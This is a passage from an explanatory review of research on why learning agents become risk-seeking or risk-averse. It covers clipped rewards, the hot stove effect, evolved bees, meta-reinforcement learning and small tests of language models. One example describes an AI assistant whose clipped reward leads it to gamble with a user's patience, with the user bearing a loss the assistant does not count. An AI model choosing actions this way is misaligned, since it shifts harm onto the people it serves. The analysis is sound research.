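The agent maximises its average total of clipped rewards over a fixed number of rounds. The value of having a budget b in round t is

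vₜ(b) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′ | b) vₜ₊₁(b′)

where the sum covers every possible next budget b′ above zero. The first term is the clipped reward from the present round. It favours risk, because clipping reduces large losses but leaves large gains intact. The second term is the value of surviving into later rounds. It favours caution, because a bankrupt agent can't earn anything more.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove how the balance depends on the budget and the number of rounds left. With a large enough budget, the agent chooses the action with the highest average reward, because no run of bad luck could bankrupt it before the end. It needs less budget for this as the end approaches. With a small budget and many rounds left, the agent tends to choose the action most likely to keep it from going bankrupt, even if another has a higher average reward. With a small budget and few rounds left,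 it chooses the action with the best upside and ignores how bad the downside is. Similarly, the bird with low reserves should avoid risks at noon but take them at dusk.

One of their examples is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's patience. A moderate answer pleases the user 90% of the time, which adds 10 to the budget, and otherwise subtracts 20, for an average gain of 7. A very detailed answer pleases the user 95% of the time, which also adds 10, but otherwise subtracts 100, for an average gain of 4.5. When the budget is large, the assistant should give the moderate answer. When the budget is 10 and only one round remains, a failure with either answer can subtract only the 10 that is left. The moderate answer then gains 8 on average and the detailed one 9, so the assistant should give the detailed one. When the budget is small and many rounds remain, it should ask the user for more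 information, which always adds 1.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the detailed answer "risk-seeking", though they note that this is not the standard definition. They call an agent risk-seeking if it picks the action with the highest score when only good outcomes count, where the score is the chance of a good outcome times its average size. By the standard definition, the assistant is risk-neutral, because it picks the answer with the higher average after clipping. The detailed answer is less likely to end the conversation than the moderate one (5% against 10%), but choosing it is dangerous because the user bears a loss of 100 and the assistant counts only 10 of it.

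### The coin game

In a simple game, the number of rounds can reverse the agent's choice. The agent starts with a budget of 1, and in each round it can take a sure 1 or flip a coin that wins or loses 10 with equal odds. Before clipping, the flip averages zero, which is less than the sure 1. Backward induction finds the best strategy by working from the last round back to the first.

In the last round, an agent with a budget b of 10 or less can finish with b + 1 for sure. If it flips, it finishes with b + 10 or nothing, an average of b/2 + 5. Flipping is better if b is below 8.

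In a game of three rounds, an agent that wins a flip in the first round has 11. It could take a sure 1 twice and finish with 13. If it flips again, it will have either 21 or 1. With 21 it should take the sure 1 and finish with 22, and with 1 it should flip and finish with 5.5 on average. Flipping in the second round therefore gives an average of 13.75, which is more than 13, so the agent should flip. An agent that takes the sure 1 in the first round has 2, and from there it can finish with 6.5 on average.

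The first flip is worth half of 13.75, or 6.875, because losing it leaves the agent with nothing. This is more than the 6.5 from starting with the sure 1, so the agent should flip.

With ten rounds, the agent should take the sure 1 every time, which leaves it with 11. If it flips first and wins, its best plan is to play safe from then on and finish with 20, but it wins only half of the time, so flipping first is worth 10 on average. Over n rounds, always playing safe leaves the agent with n + 1, while flipping first and then playing safe leaves it with (n + 10)/2 on average. Always playing safe is therefore better when there are more than eight rounds.

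Discounting has the same effect as a short game. If the game continues as long as the agent has money, a risk-neutral agent should take the sure 1 if its γ is above 0.875, which corresponds to a planning horizon of eight steps, and flip if it is lower. A hazard the agent can't control also makes survival less valuable, so it can make flipping the better choice. In this narrow case, short-sightedness leads to gambling, as commonly predicted, but only because the agent is close to ruin and escapes most of the loss.

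Jarne Ornia and colleagues also described the game to five language models. Three of them, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. All three chose the flip in the three-round game and the sure 1 in the ten-round game. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which answer without this step, chose the sure 1 in both. The reasoning models switched to the sure 1 in the three-round game when the researchers told them to answer quickly.

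This test was very small, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues present it only as an illustration. They told the models to maximise expected returns, so the test measured whether the models could calculate the best choice, not whether they were inclined to gamble. The rules also did not make clear whether a player who lost 10 with a budget of 1 would owe the other 9. If the debt counts, taking the sure 1 is correct in both games, and the models without reasoning made no mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in the ten-round game, but its calculation ignored limited liability, and the same method would have given the wrong answer in the three-round game.

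### Why a bigger penalty may not help

Limited liability is a problem when someone else has to bear the loss that the agent avoids. An agent that trades for a company stops when the company goes bankrupt, but the owner may still have debts to pay. Penalising the bad outcome more heavily doesn't help when the agent's budget is nearly empty. In the last round of the coin game, an agent with a budget of 1 loses 1 whether the penalty for a bad flip is 10 or 1,000, so it flips either way.

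Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a designer can instead raise the reward for the outcomes of a safer action. In the last round of the coin game, the sure option would have to give a reward above 4.5, the average clipped reward from flipping. The proof requires that the safer action shares no outcomes with the one to avoid. If every action could lead to the bad outcome, the designer can't guarantee that the agent will avoid it.

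A designer who writes the reward function can also leave the reward unclipped. The agent would then receive the full −10 on the step that ends the episode, even if its budget was only 1. It would have no reason to flip, because the flip's average reward would be zero and the agent might also lose the remaining rounds.

A longer horizon encourages caution by making survival more valuable. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate how many rounds a designer must add before the agent prefers a safer action to a riskier one. The number is roughly proportional to the value the agent can already expect, divided by the difference in survival chances between the two actions, so the designer may have to add many rounds if the safer action is only slightly safer. In one of their examples, the agent gave up the risky action only when the horizon grew from 100 to 200 rounds.

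Lengthening the horizon can also make a poor agent too cautious, like an assistant that keeps asking for more information and never answers. It doesn't remove the incentive to gamble in the final rounds, when an agent that is still poor has little future left to protect. These results assume that the agent knows the odds and plans perfectly. An agent that has to learn the odds might take a long time to discover that gambling helps near the end, or might never discover it.

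### Mice and agents in a maze

The threat of termination makes an agent cautious only if the agent would lose future reward, and in many training environments it would lose very little. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared eight mice with trained agents in a maze patrolled by a predator. The thirsty mice crossed the maze to reach water while a robot chased them and blew air at any it caught. The agents crossed a simulated copy of the maze and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal uncaught and −1 for being caught.

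The mice reached the goal uncaught in 86% of runs and the agents in about 80%, but they behaved differently on the way. The mice waited near the entrance in about 28% of runs, while the agents never did. About 70% of the mice's paths followed the walls, while the agents took direct routes through the middle. The mice took 14 steps per run on average, and the agents took 7. Han and colleagues describe the agents as risking "death" for small gains in efficiency. In a few further trials, ChatGPT controlled the simulated mouse and also entered the maze without waiting, even as it described its moves as cautious.

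Han and colleagues suggest that the agents were reckless because they could not fail permanently. The standard objective adds up rewards within one episode, and the next episode starts afresh. An agent therefore loses the same amount of reward by being caught whether it has one more run ahead or a million. If its first capture ended all future runs, an agent with an 80% success rate would reach the goal four times on average before being caught, and one with an 86% success rate would reach it about six times. An agent would then have reason to wait a long time for a small improvement in safety.

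Even so, the agents' behavior doesn't obviously follow from their objective. Their γ was 0.995, so taking seven extra steps would reduce the value of reaching the goal by only about 3.5%. Assuming every run ends in either success or capture, the extra steps would be worthwhile if they raised the success rate from 80% to just over 81%. Either waiting helped the simulated agents less than this, or they had not found the best policy. The mice may also have been more careful than the experiment required, since the robot only blew air at them and their caution probably evolved where capture meant death.

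Han and colleagues then tried to make the agents behave more like mice. When they multiplied the penalties in the agents' stored experience by 200, the agents explored more of the maze and followed the walls more often, but still did not wait. A larger penalty could change behaviour here because no budget limited the loss. The agents began to wait only after the researchers added a further penalty for states where the estimated values of different actions varied widely, and then in about 32% of runs. Training was unstable, and the cautious behaviour appeared only with particular settings.

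## Why learning from experience tends to produce risk aversion

An agent that learns by trial and error can come to avoid variable options even when it has no budget to lose and no dislike of risk. Similarly, someone who has a bad first meal at a restaurant may never go back, and so never find out that the cook was having an off night. If the first meal had been unusually good, they would have returned, and later meals would have corrected their opinion. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided cold ones too. They offer it as an alternative explanation for behaviour that observers usually put down to risk aversion.

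The effect arises even with the simplest learning rule:

V ← V + α(r − V)

where V is the agent's estimate of an option's value, r is the reward it has just received and α is the learning rate. Suppose a safe arm always pays 1, a risky arm pays 0 or 2 with equal odds, and both estimates start at 1. The agent uses a softmax rule, which selects the risky arm with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_risky − V_safe)))

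Here β, the inverse temperature, determines how strongly the estimates control the choice. In this example it is 5.

With an α of 0.5, one bad draw lowers the risky arm's estimate to 0.5. The agent then picks that arm on only about 8% of trials, so it waits 13 trials on average before it can correct the underestimate. A good draw raises the estimate to 1.5, and the agent picks the arm on 92% of trials, which usually exposes the overestimate almost immediately. With an α of 0.1, a bad draw lowers the estimate only to 0.9, and the agent still picks the risky arm on 38% of trials.

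The same reasoning gives the agent's long-run behaviour. The risky arm's estimate stays the same until the agent next tries that arm, and the average wait is 1 + e^(β(1−V)) trials. In the long run, the risky arm's share of all trials is therefore

1 / (1 + E[e^(β(1−V))])

where the average E is over the estimates that follow each draw. Those estimates average 1, so they are correct on the whole. But low estimates lengthen the wait by far more than high ones shorten it, so the share is always below a half.

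| Risky arm pays | Learning rate | Chance of choosing it after one bad draw | Long-run share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or 1.5 | 0.1 | 44% | 46% |
| 0.5 or 1.5 | 0.5 | 22% | 29% |
| 0 or 2 | 0.1 | 38% | 34% |
| 0 or 2 | 0.5 | 8% | 6% |

### Unpredictable rewards and caution

The table poses a problem for the popular version of life-history theory, which predicts that volatility should make an agent take more risks. When the underlying rewards change over time, a good learner needs a high learning rate, as the Kalman filter formula showed, and a high learning rate strengthens the hot stove effect. Volatility should therefore make this kind of agent more cautious.

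Noise has a less certain effect. Doubling the spread of the risky arm's rewards cuts that arm's share of trials from 29% to 6% if the learning rate α stays at 0.5. But a good learner responds to noise by learning more slowly. If the agent also lowered α to 0.1, the share would be 34%, slightly higher than before the noise increased.

The bias persists in the short run even if an agent gives all past rewards equal weight. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) considers a learner that samples an option less after a poor start but never abandons it. Rewards average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is negative. An initial average of +1 typically shrinks to about 0.17, because ten new samples outweigh the first two, while an initial average of −1 typically shrinks only to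 −0.67. Across all learners, the final estimate averages −0.141, and 58.7% of them underestimate the option. The bias grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the rewards and fades as samples accumulate.

Even Bayesian learners, who take full account of how much data they have, are affected. Denrell proves that their beliefs are correct on average across learners. But if rewards and prior beliefs are normally distributed, most of these learners underestimate the option when they sample it more after a good start, and a minority with high estimates balances them.

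It is often sensible for a learner to stop sampling an option that looks poor, because further samples reduce its reward. An impatient agent has even less reason to continue, because it puts less value on what it could learn, as in Tannira and Bettencourt's choice between a known and an untried option. Short-sightedness can therefore strengthen this form of caution, which works against the popular prediction that agents become both short-sighted and risk-seeking.

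The agent avoids the risky arm because it underestimates the arm's average reward, so its caution is not a risk attitude in the strict sense. If it could read the odds of each gamble, it would be indifferent between the two arms. The low estimate can become permanent if training stops. With an α of 0.5 and rewards of 0 or 2, the estimate is too low about 96% of the time. Freezing the agent at a random moment and having it always choose the arm with the higher estimate would almost certainly produce one that never gambles. More training would not reliably fix this, since the same learning rule would keep producing low estimates.

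### Bees that evolved to learn fast

Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002) show in *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments* how a changeable world can lead to risk aversion through fast learning. They simulated bees that chose where to land in a field of blue and yellow flowers. A small neural network controlled each bee, and 28 genes set the network's structure, starting weights and learning rule. Each generation had 100 bees, which made 100 landings each. Bees that collected more nectar were more likely to reproduce, and their offspring inherited their genes but not what they had learned.

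One flower colour always gave 0.7 microlitres of nectar. The other gave 1 microlitre in a fifth of its flowers and nothing in the rest, an average of 0.2. The better colour varied between generations, and the two colours swapped roles at an unpredictable point in the middle of each bee's life. A bee therefore could not inherit the right preference and had to learn it, then relearn it after the swap. After 500 generations, five of the ten evolutionary runs had produced bees that learned from rewards, with very high learning rates of around 0.8.

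Niv and colleagues then tested 200 of these bees on two colours of flower that gave the same amount of nectar on average. One colour always gave 0.5 microlitres, and the other gave 1 microlitre half the time and nothing otherwise. The bees clearly preferred the constant flowers. With a learning rate of 0.8, a single empty flower lowers a bee's estimate from 0.5 to 0.1, and the bee then stays with the constant colour.

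Niv and colleagues also tested whether the bees had inherited a preference for constant flowers, which had been the better ones throughout their evolution. They evolved new populations in which both colours were constant, one giving 0.8 microlitres and the other 0.3. The colours still swapped roles during each life. These bees had no evolutionary history of variable flowers, but they avoided them just as clearly in the test.

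When the researchers fixed the learning rate at different values in already evolved bees, higher rates produced more risk aversion. They also proved that a bee using this kind of rule visits the variable flower less than half the time at any learning rate above zero. The proof covers a choice between one constant and one variable option, but in simulations the bees were also risk-averse when both options were variable.

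Real bumblebees behave similarly. In an earlier experiment that Niv and colleagues describe, bees made about 85% of their visits to flowers that always held 2 microlitres of nectar, even though the other flowers held the same amount on average, with 6 microlitres in a third of them and none in the rest. The simulations show that learning alone can produce this preference, but real bees may have it for another reason, since a bee that gained less from each extra drop of nectar would make the same choice.

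Fast learning also had unusually few drawbacks in these environments. When both colours of flower gave constant rewards, a bee could learn everything about a colour from one visit. When one colour was variable, its average reward was so much lower that a bee lost little by abandoning it after an empty flower. Fast learning would have worked less well with noisier rewards, but the researchers could not find out what would have evolved instead. When they made both colours variable, the bees were still choosing at random after thousands of generations.

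### Time to explore without consequences

If caution comes from a few early failures, a protected period for exploration might prevent it. Robb and Hougen tested this in *On Reinforcement Learning, Nurturing, and the Evolution of Risk Neutrality* by letting the learning rate evolve in populations of 50 agents. Each agent made up to 500 choices. In the "nurturing" condition, an agent's first 150 rewards did not affect its chance of reproducing.

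Robb and Hougen call a learning rate near 0 "risk-neutral" and one near 1 "risk-averse", which mixes up how an agent learns with what it prefers, though the two are closely related in this setting. Agents chose between a safe option that gave a reward of 100 and a risky one that gave 0 or 220, an average of 110. They initially expected 100 from each. With the softmax rule and temperature that Robb and Hougen used, an agent with a learning rate of 0.2 that got 0 from the risky option on its first try would have about a 27% chance of choosing it next time. With a learning rate of 0.8, the chance would be about 2%.

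The results with these two options were the opposite of what the researchers expected. The average learning rate mostly ended around 0.2 in thirty long runs without protection, and almost always around 0.8 in thirty runs with it. Robb and Hougen suggest that a few lucky risk-takers took over the unprotected populations.

The expected pattern appeared only after Robb and Hougen added a third option, which paid 0 or 150 (75 on average). Agents without protection then usually took the sure 100 over either gamble, while protected agents learned to choose the good gamble and avoid the bad one. This is weak evidence that protection reduces risk aversion in general, because Robb and Hougen had tried several other set-ups that failed, and they illustrate the outcome mainly with the records of individual agents.

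Protection alone might not prevent the hot stove effect. It removes the harm from an unlucky result, but the agent still lowers its estimate of the option and avoids it afterwards. To prevent the effect, the protected period would have to make agents keep trying options that had given poor results.

### Selection on gambling

Evolution can also favour caution in agents that don't learn. Suppose 99 agents each take a sure payoff of 1, while one takes a 1% chance of 100. All have the same average payoff, but if offspring depend on payoffs, the gambler has a 99% chance of leaving none, in which case its strategy dies out and can't win the large payoff in a later generation.

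In *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history*, Kolodny and Stern (2017) measured how strong this pressure is. Half of their simulated agents always received 10, and the other half received 5 or 15 with equal odds. When agents made one such choice in their lives and reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, the safe strategy took over in 53% to 56% of runs. With ten choices per life, the advantage was too small to detect because good and bad luck largely cancelled out. Selection of this kind therefore favours caution mainly in rare decisions with large consequences.

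Population size, which ranged from 10 to 1,000, mattered little in these runs. Earlier simulations had found a clear preference for safety only in populations of fewer than 1,000, or in larger ones divided into groups of about 150 or fewer. Kolodny and Stern attribute the disagreement to small differences between the models.

Scarce rewards can strengthen the pressure towards caution. *Pay-off scarcity causes evolution of risk-aversion and extreme altruism* models an environment where payoffs are so rare that most agents have never received one. Any payoff then puts an agent ahead of its neighbours, and a larger one brings no further advantage. Evolution favours strategies that reduce the chance of getting nothing, even if riskier strategies have higher average payoffs. This environment is harsh in the sense that the average reward is low, but it produces risk aversion, the opposite of what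 life-history theory is supposed to predict.

Risk taking spreads when only the best performers reproduce. If the top 10% of Kolodny and Stern's agents become parents, nearly all the parents are gamblers who received 15, because nobody who played safe can score above 10. If the top 75% become parents, everyone who played safe reproduces and caution spreads. Lucky gamblers also took over in every condition when Robb and Hougen chose each parent as the best of up to five agents instead of the better of two. A developer who trains many agents and keeps only the highest scorer could select for gambling in the same way, particularly if each score comes from a short test.

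The distribution of a gamble's payoffs also matters. When the top 20% reproduced, most gambles with the same mean and variance favoured risk takers. But a gamble that yielded 25 10% of the time and 8.33 otherwise favoured caution, because too few gamblers won to fill the top 20%.

### What weakens or reverses the bias

The most direct remedy for the hot stove effect is to show the agent what it would have received from the option it did not choose. In the example with rewards of 0 or 2, the risky arm's estimate would then change on every trial, and low estimates would last no longer than high ones. The agent would choose the risky arm on 50% of trials instead of 6%, even with an α of 0.5. A simulator can sometimes provide the unchosen option's reward by running both options from the same state, although this takes extra computing time.

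Forced exploration takes fewer resources but is less effective. If the agent chose at random on a fifth of trials and used the softmax rule on the rest, the risky arm's share of choices would rise only to about 27%. Optimistic starting values help for a while. If the risky arm's estimate started at 3, one bad draw would lower it to 1.5, and the agent would probably try again. A second bad draw would lower it to 0.75, and the usual bias against the risky arm would set in. The common starting value of zero is optimistic where most rewards are penalties and pessimistic where most are gains. Changing an environment from gains to penalties can therefore make an agent explore more at first, even if its attitude to risk stays the same.

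A designer can also use different learning rates for good and bad surprises. If these rates are α₊ and α₋, the average estimate for the risky arm is

V = 2α₊ / (α₊ + α₋)

If the agent learns at a rate of 0.15 from good surprises and 0.05 from bad ones, its estimate of the gamble's value averages 1.5, well above the true average of 1. Swapping the rates lowers the average estimate to 0.5. Mihatsch and Neuneier weighted good and bad surprises unequally to give reinforcement learning agents a chosen attitude to risk. In the example with an α of 0.1, learning about 30% faster from good surprises than from bad ones would cancel the hot stove effect.

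Unlike the hot stove effect, unequal learning rates distort the estimate even if the agent sees the outcome of every option. They can also be useful. Some later distributional methods learn many estimates at once, each weighting good and bad surprises differently. Together these estimates describe the spread of possible returns, and the designer can choose how cautiously the agent acts on them.

Broekens and Baarslag (2014), in *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error*, trained agents in small grid worlds and changed how the agents calculated surprises. Assuming that they would choose good actions in future did not make agents gamble, but extreme optimism, which added the assumption that they could control the outcomes of those actions, led to persistent gambling. Oyarzun and Sarin (2011), in *Learning and Risk Aversion*, show more generally that some learning rules shift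 choices towards the safest actions and others towards the riskiest, though the learner holds no beliefs about the odds. An experimenter therefore has to rule out the learning rule as the cause before attributing a trained agent's risk aversion or risk seeking to its environment.

Rare disasters can make a learner look risk-seeking for a time. Suppose the risky arm gives a reward of 1.1 on 99% of tries and −8.9 on the rest, so it still averages 1. After 20 tries, 82% of agents will not have seen a loss, and they will prefer the risky arm to a certain reward of 1. After a loss, an agent with an α of 0.5 will practically never choose the risky arm again. Two agents with the same learning rule could therefore show opposite attitudes to risk after training in the same environment, depending on whether they experienced a loss.

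Evidence on larger agents is less direct. *Follow the Winners* (2026) analyses several methods for training neural networks, including one that learns from the best of a group of attempts. Suppose an agent makes four attempts, choosing each time between a certain reward of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2. If it is equally likely to choose either option, the best attempt will be a gamble about 68% of the time, so learning only from the best attempt would teach it to gamble more. The paper predicts limited risk-seeking for such methods, and risk neutrality for GRPO, a common method that scores each attempt relative to the rest of its group. However, GRPO failed to find the best option when rewards included rare, extremely large values.

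*Follow the Winners* tested these risk profiles on simple choices between options. It also trained a simulated running robot for a billion steps, but only to check that the new method worked on a harder task. Neither experiment measures the hot stove effect, which might be stronger or weaker in a neural network than in a table of separate estimates. Because a network generalises, one bad draw could lower its estimates for similar options that the agent has never tried. But good results from similar options could also raise the estimate for the option that produced the bad draw, without the agent trying it again.

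## What agents carry over from volatile rewards and short lifetimes

In most of the examples so far, a designer chose the learning rule and the agent learned only which options were good. In meta-reinforcement learning, the agent trains on many tasks and develops its own way of learning new ones. Its training can then affect how quickly it revises its estimates and how long it explores, as well as the estimates themselves.

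### Two loops of learning

In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent neural network, which can remember because its activity at each step feeds into the next. At the start of every episode, they wiped this memory and gave the network a new task, such as choosing between two slot-machine arms with unknown odds. On each trial, the network received its last action and reward as inputs, then chose again.

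The outer loop is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of its connections, to increase the reward the network collects over whole episodes. The better arm differs from task to task, so the network does better with weights that make its activity track which arm has been giving rewards than with weights that make it always choose the same arm. This tracking is the inner loop. If the left arm gives a reward on three trials in a row, the network's activity shifts and it becomes more likely to choose left again, although its weights haven't changed.

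Wang and colleagues froze the network's weights after training, and it still learned each new task. When it chose between two arms with unrelated odds of reward, it lost less reward than two standard algorithms but more than the best known method. Without the reward input, the network chose at random.

Researchers can train two identical networks in different environments, freeze their weights and test both in the same place. This is the closest artificial match to the idea that an early environment shapes the adult. Any difference in behaviour must come from the training environments or from chance in training. The networks may differ in how they respond to new experience, as some psychologists claim people do after different childhoods. The match is imperfect because the network loses its memory after every task, so its weights keep only what is useful across thousands of short lives, which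 is more like evolution than a single childhood.

Wang and colleagues tested networks outside their training conditions. In each task, one arm gave a reward 90%, 75% or 60% of the time, and the other did so 10%, 25% or 40% of the time, respectively. Networks trained on the 90% or 75% version also did well on the 60% version, but those trained on the 60% version did relatively poorly on the others. In the 60% version, one reward from an arm raises the probability that it is the better one from 50% to only 60%, compared with 90% in the easiest version. A network used to such weak evidence might be too slow to settle on an arm when the evidence is strong, or it may never have fully solved its own harder task.

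### A learning rate that follows volatility

In another of their experiments, the arms gave rewards with probabilities p and 1 − p, and p jumped often in volatile episodes and rarely in stable ones. Only the network's own rewards indicated which kind of episode it was in.

Wang and colleagues inferred a learning rate from the network's choices, because a network like this has none they could read off directly. They assumed that it used the same simple learning rule as the agents in the hot stove example, then looked for the learning rate α that made its choices most probable. Suppose the estimates are 0.8 for the left arm and 0.3 for the right, and the left arm gives no reward. An α of 0.2 lowers the left estimate to 0.64, so the network should stay with the left arm. An α of 0.7 lowers it to 0.24, so the network should switch. A network that often switches after one failure therefore gets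 a high fitted α.

The researchers fitted α separately to blocks of ten episodes of the same kind and found that it was higher in volatile blocks. As a check, they applied the method to a simple learner with a fixed α of 0.5, the best single value for this mix of episodes. The method recovered the same α in both kinds of block, so it had not created the difference found in the network. The network also lost less reward than this learner.

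The higher learning rate was a response to the current episode, not a lasting disposition. Training had taught the network to adjust this rate. To find out whether volatile training has a lasting effect, researchers would train one network only on volatile episodes and another only on stable ones, then test both on the same mixture of episodes.

### Why volatility and noise have opposite effects

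As the Kalman filter formula showed, a good learner should learn faster under volatility and more slowly under noise. Each outcome reduces the learner's uncertainty, and volatility then increases it again before the next one. When these effects balance, the learning rate α satisfies

sα² + vα − v = 0

where v is the volatility and s is the variance of the noise.

| | Noise of 1 | Noise of 3 |
|---|---|---|
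| Volatility of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Volatility of 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The learning rate depends only on the ratio of volatility to noise, so tripling both leaves it at 0.50. Piray and Daw simulated these four conditions with a learner that had to infer both quantities from outcomes, and its learning rate changed in the same directions.

In 2007, Behrens and colleagues began a line of experiments on how volatility affects people's learning. These experiments usually compare a stable block of trials with one in which the better option keeps changing, and most have found that people learn faster in the volatile block. *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards* (2017) varied the volatility of wins and losses separately, and participants learned faster about whichever was volatile. The effect depends on how researchers estimate the learning rate. *A nonlinear relationship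 between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* (2025) averaged rates estimated trial by trial and found no effect of volatility, perhaps because the design had 120 stable trials and 170 volatile ones.

Tasks of this kind are of little use for studying noise. When a reward either arrives or doesn't, its variance depends only on its probability, so an experimenter can't change the noise without also changing the probability. The changing arms that Wang and colleagues used have the same limitation. Nassar and colleagues avoided it by asking people to predict a number that had random scatter added to it. Participants learned more slowly when there was more scatter, as the formula predicts.

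A learner that can't recognise noise will mistake it for change and learn too fast, according to Piray and Daw. An artificial agent trained only on volatile tasks might make the same mistake, because it would never have needed to recognise noise. If so, its learning rate would stay high in a stable but noisy environment, and the hot stove effect would make it avoid variable options. Volatile training would then leave the agent lastingly cautious, rather than risk-seeking as is popularly predicted. No one has tested this yet.

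### Volatility and patience in people

People also become less patient when they expect volatility. *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* (Story, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments with 158 people in total. In the first, participants learned how the prices of three farm products changed from week to week. They then chose between selling a product immediately for a fixed price and selling it at the market price up to 18 weeks later. The expected market price stayed the same over time, but the actual price became harder to predict.

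Participants discounted later sales more heavily when prices were more volatile. In a simplified version of the model that Story and colleagues fitted, a person values an expected price of X after t weeks at

X / (1 + mσ²t)

where σ² is the volatility and m is the person's aversion to risk. If mσ² is 0.05, an expected price of 10 in twelve weeks is worth 6.25 now. Tripling the volatility lowers that to 3.6. Someone with an m of zero wouldn't discount for this reason at all.

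In this model, volatility makes people impatient because they are risk-averse, whereas the popular prediction links impatience to risk-seeking. The participants also discounted some products more than others, so their level of impatience was not fixed.

### When it pays not to learn

Exploring takes time, and a short life may end before the agent benefits from what it learned. Wang and colleagues gave a network five trials with eleven arms to choose from. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and its exact reward revealed which arm gave 5. The trained network chose the eleventh arm first, although that arm gave only 0.55 on average and a guess among the other ten would have averaged 1.4. With only one trial, guessing is the better choice, so a network trained on one-trial lives would never learn to give up immediate reward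 for information.

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, worked out when an agent should stop exploring altogether. Their agent lives for T steps and chooses between a safe arm, which always pays 0, and an uncertain one. The uncertain arm's average payoff μ stays fixed during a life but differs between lives, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of σₚ. Individual payoffs scatter around μ with a standard deviation of σₗ, which is the noise. The agent tries the uncertain arm n times, then keeps whichever arm looks better. The best number of tries is the n that maximises

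−n + E[(T − n) × μ × P(μ̂ > 0)]

where μ̂ is the agent's estimate of μ after n tries. The first term is the average cost of trying the arm. The second is what the agent can expect to earn in the rest of its life by staying with the uncertain arm only if the estimate is positive.

Suppose σₚ and σₗ are both 1. The uncertain arm is then better than the safe one in 16% of lives. If a life lasts 100 steps, the agent should try the uncertain arm twice, which earns it about 2.3 on average over its life. If a life lasts 40 steps or fewer, it should never try the arm. Doubling the noise raises this limit to 163 steps, and at 164 steps the best number of tries jumps from zero to four. Lange and Sprekeler's calculation fixes the number of tries in advance. If the agent could give up after one very bad draw, exploring would be worthwhile in somewhat shorter lives.

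They then trained recurrent networks with different lifetimes, amounts of noise and ranges of tasks. The networks behaved much as the formula predicts, with a sharp border between those that explored and those that did not. Longer lifetimes made exploring worthwhile under more conditions.

On one side of the border, a network always chose the safe arm, even in tests where the other arm was better. Its internal activity settled into the same pattern every time, whereas the activity of a network that had learned to explore settled into one of two patterns, depending on which arm was better. The first network therefore had a lasting disposition to avoid the uncertain arm, which experience within a test could not change.

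Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. When exploring was slightly better than not exploring, some networks never tried the uncertain arm, while the rest explored and learned. Further from the border where exploring stops being worthwhile, all 1,000 behaved alike. A researcher who compared a few agents from a harsh environment with a few from a mild one could therefore mistake a difference in starting weights for an effect of the environment. Averages would also be misleading, because many networks would be far from the average.

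### A habit left by short lifetimes

Lange and Sprekeler also trained agents in a small grid world with three rewards. The smallest was easy to reach and always in the same place. The medium one could be in any of five places and the largest in any of eleven, but neither moved during an agent's lifetime. The agent returned to its starting corner after each reward, so once it had found a good one, it could keep going back to it.

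The researchers trained agents with different lifetimes, some as short as 10 steps, and tested all of them for 100 steps. Agents trained with the shortest lifetimes kept walking to the small, certain reward. Those trained with longer lifetimes looked for the medium reward, and those trained with the longest lifetimes looked for the largest.

An agent that learns to take small, quick rewards in short lifetimes can miss out on much more reward if it keeps doing so in longer ones. Suppose the small reward is worth 1 and takes 5 steps to reach. The large one is worth 5 and takes 20 steps to find the first time, then 10 steps on each later trip. In a life of 10 steps, the agent can collect the small reward twice but has no time to find the large one. In a life of 100 steps, it can collect a total of 20 from the small reward or 45 from the large one.

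Choosing the small reward was optimal in training, and the agents remained disposed to choose it in the test. Heavy discounting in the objective can't explain this, because γ was at least 0.99 by the end of training. The agents may instead have acted on an outdated expectation, like Wary's. They received a signal of how much time had passed, but Lange and Sprekeler scaled it to run from −1 to 1. If the longer test used the same scale, an agent had little sign at the start that it would live longer than before.

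The agents gave up a larger reward that would take time to find, and they preferred a certain reward to an uncertain one. They therefore looked short-sighted and risk-averse, not risk-seeking as popularly predicted. The two traits occur together here because exploring takes time and its reward is uncertain, so an agent that stops exploring will seem both impatient and cautious.

For the same reason, the experiment can't measure either trait separately. The small reward was closer as well as more certain, and in the long test the alternatives were worth more on average. The agents could have avoided the larger rewards without disliking variability.

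A fixed lifetime also differs from a constant risk of dying. With a 10% risk at each step, lives last about 10 steps on average, but 35% last longer than 10 steps and 12% last longer than 20. An agent trained this way would sometimes live long enough to benefit from exploring, so its habit of not exploring might be weaker. Lange and Sprekeler suspect that rapid change in the environment would act like a short lifetime, because in both cases what the agent has learned soon stops being useful.

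Agents trained with long lifetimes also kept habits from training. Agents performed worse the more their test lifetime differed from their training lifetime, whether it was longer or shorter. But when they had too little time left to reach a distant reward, they switched to the small one nearby.

### Exploration when tasks repeat

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) varied how long an agent's knowledge stayed useful without setting a fixed lifetime. After each episode, there was a 1/n chance that a new task would replace the current one, so each task lasted n episodes on average. The agent was a small language model that they had retrained to estimate the value of actions. Its objective contained only reward, with no bonus for exploring.

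The agent was tested on a three-armed bandit and on a grid world where it had to find a goal while avoiding holes. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the performance of random behaviour and 1 is that of an agent that already knows the task.

| Average episodes per task | Three-armed bandit | Grid world |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

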